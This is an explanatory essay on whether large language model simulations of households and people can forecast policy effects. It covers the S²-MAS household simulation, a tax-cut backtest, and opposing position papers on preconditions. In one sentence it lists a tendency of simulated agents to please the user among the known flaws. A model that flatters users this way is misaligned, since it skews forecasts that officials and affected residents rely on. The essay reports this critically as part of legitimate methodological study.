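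Field experiments, which test interventions in everyday settings, come closer. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether models could forecast the results of such experiments. According to Madden, the models could predict outcomes of economic field experiments but had blind spots on subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms. A trial of a policy on parental leave or integration would involve those subjects, though a trial of a bus pass might not.

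Training on past experiments can make a model's answers more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies were 36% closer to the distribution of human responses. However, Li and Ji found that realistic answers were only a weak guide to accurate treatment effects.

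### S²-MAS: 500 million household personas

The most ambitious attempt to simulate responses to policy is probably *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the University of Hong Kong. It used Chinese household survey data to construct 500 million household personas, each with 36 characteristics such as income, debt and education. A small model called YN-mini chooses between financial options for each household. A separate program then calculates the household's cash, debts and spending month by month, so no household can spend money it doesn't have.

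YN-mini was trained on 2.9 million real survey answers and household characteristics, then tested on 240,458 records from other respondents. It was right 74.6% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than always guessing the most common answer to each question (71.8%). The 13 other models in the full test all did worse than this rule, although several were better at predicting less common answers. On a smaller sample, GPT-6 Astra was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for YN-mini.

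This is a proper held-out check of survey answers, but it doesn't test whether YN-mini can predict how a household would react to a change.

In the main demonstration, YN-mini simulated whether each of 12 million synthetic households would postpone a purchase of 20,000 yuan or borrow to pay for half or all of it. The simulation was then repeated with the price and credit limit both raised to 30,000 yuan. Average spending over the year rose by 2,887 yuan, and the share of households that defaulted rose by 1.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues did not compare these figures with real borrowing.

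There are good reasons to doubt them. All 2,364,307 households with a decision-maker aged 65 or over postponed the purchase both times, as did 99.96% of those aged 55 to 64. Li and colleagues say that the age pattern needs checking against real demand before anyone uses it for forecasting. The model would be a poor choice for a council simulating an offer to over-65s, because it might predict that none of them would accept.

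The language of the prompt also affected the results. In a smaller version of the task, based on 207 household records, the same increase in price and credit raised average spending by 17,148 yuan when the descriptions were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese, even though the households' finances were identical. The 12-million-household simulation used English, and adding more households would not show which language gave the better answer.

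#### The 2018 tax cut

Li and colleagues also tested their approach on a past policy change. In October 2018, China raised the amount of monthly pay exempt from income tax from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan and changed the tax brackets. They simulated the spending of 1,060 real urban households from September to December, with and without the tax cut, and compared the predicted annual totals with what the households had spent. The tax cut was worth an average of 221 yuan per household over this period. YN-Lite-4B and YN-master-9B are larger models from the same team.

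| Method | Average error in annual spending, in yuan | Simulated effect of the tax cut on spending, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Assume spending stays the same as before | 52,421 | – |
| Economic model of a fully rational household | 53,128 | +250 |
| YN-Lite-4B | 53,990 | +503 |
| YN-master-9B | 51,312 | −904 |
| YN-mini | 72,430 | −2,006 |

YN-master-9B had the smallest error, but it was only 2% better than assuming that nothing had changed. It predicted average spending of 79,746 yuan, about 20% below the real figure of 99,301. That 20% gap understates the model's error, because every method used the households' earlier spending for the first eight months of the year. If those months were right, YN-master-9B's prediction for the other four was about 39% too low.

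Its forecast of how much people spend was the most accurate, but it implausibly predicted that households would respond to a tax cut of 221 yuan by spending 904 yuan less. YN-mini, which made the decisions for the 12 million households, had both the largest error and the largest predicted fall in spending.

The comparison with real spending can't show which response was right, because that would require similar households that the reform did not affect, and a national reform leaves very few. Li and colleagues also couldn't confirm that the 1,060 households were absent from the data used to develop the models.

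### The case for preconditions

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that simulations of this kind can mislead a well-meaning government if they are inaccurate, and can help a malicious one if they are accurate, for example by predicting which immigration raids would drive out the most people.

They therefore set three preconditions for using a simulation in consequential decisions:

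- **Simulations of marginalised groups are not neutral.** Developers should check them against what members of those groups report, as well as against historical data, and disclose the differences within a group that the model misses.
- **The people simulated take part.** They should help choose the scenarios, assumptions and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and be able to contest the results before these inform a recommendation.
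- **Someone is accountable.** The public record should name who made each important choice, the organisation that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by the decision should have a formal way to challenge it.

The argument about historical data is especially strong. If officials discouraged some residents from applying for an earlier bus pass, the records will show low take-up among them. A model that fits those records perfectly will make the effect of discrimination look like a lack of interest. Luo and colleagues add that a provisional figure can gain authority once it appears in an official document, because later models may use it as their baseline.

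### The case for simulations

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, begin with the shortcomings of research on people. Samples are often unrepresentative, many people refuse to take part, and researchers in poorer countries may be unable to afford a study. Some questions, such as the effect of a large change in national policy, cannot be tested on people beforehand, so an imperfect simulation might be better than nothing.

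The position paper also cites encouraging results. One team interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model. The model predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced those answers themselves two weeks later. In the 70 experiments, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the results after an adjustment for measurement error. That corresponds to about 83% of the variation, not the 91% the paper reports.

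Anthis and colleagues list five problems with LLM simulations of people: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, reasoning unlike a person's, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They consider all five tractable. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a wrong answer does little harm, and consider large policy experiments among the hardest applications.

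### Where they really differ

Neither side would base the budget for the transport pass on a current simulation. Both want far better validation, and Luo and colleagues also see value in using simulations to explore scenarios such as the evacuation of a large event. Li, Das and Shirado (2025) take a similar view in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, a study of emergency preparedness. They found that simulations can become useful under specific design conditions, but not equally in every area of policy.

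Researchers disagree about whether these simulations can be validated. Luo and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy tests don't work, because nobody can observe the result of a policy that never happened. Anthis and colleagues think human studies can at least test the parts of a large simulation. They have the better argument for the pass, because the council could offer it to half the eligible residents by lottery and compare their behaviour with the simulation's forecast. But Luo and colleagues' argument is stronger for China's tax reform. Researchers could test how individual households respond to extra income, but not how prices, wages and employers would adjust when the whole country gets it at once.

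The two papers disagree more deeply about whether accuracy would be enough. Anthis and colleagues mainly ask how to make simulations accurate and verifiable, and discuss whether anyone should build them only in a short appendix. Luo and colleagues argue that greater accuracy makes some of the dangers worse. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that a longer application form would cut take-up of the pass from 70% to 40%. A council could use that prediction to help older people by shortening the form, or to save money by lengthening it and issuing 34 fewer passes, without ever voting to cut the scheme. Better validation would make the simulation more useful for either purpose.

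The preconditions also have weaknesses. Luo and colleagues treat any conflict between a model and a community's account as a failure of the model, but the residents who come forward may not be typical either. Full co-design and independent validation would also be expensive for a small scheme, and a council that couldn't afford them might use a spreadsheet guess that nobody validates. But participation need not cost much in a town this size. The council could invite all 300 older residents to the village hall, show them the forecast, and ask who would use the pass.
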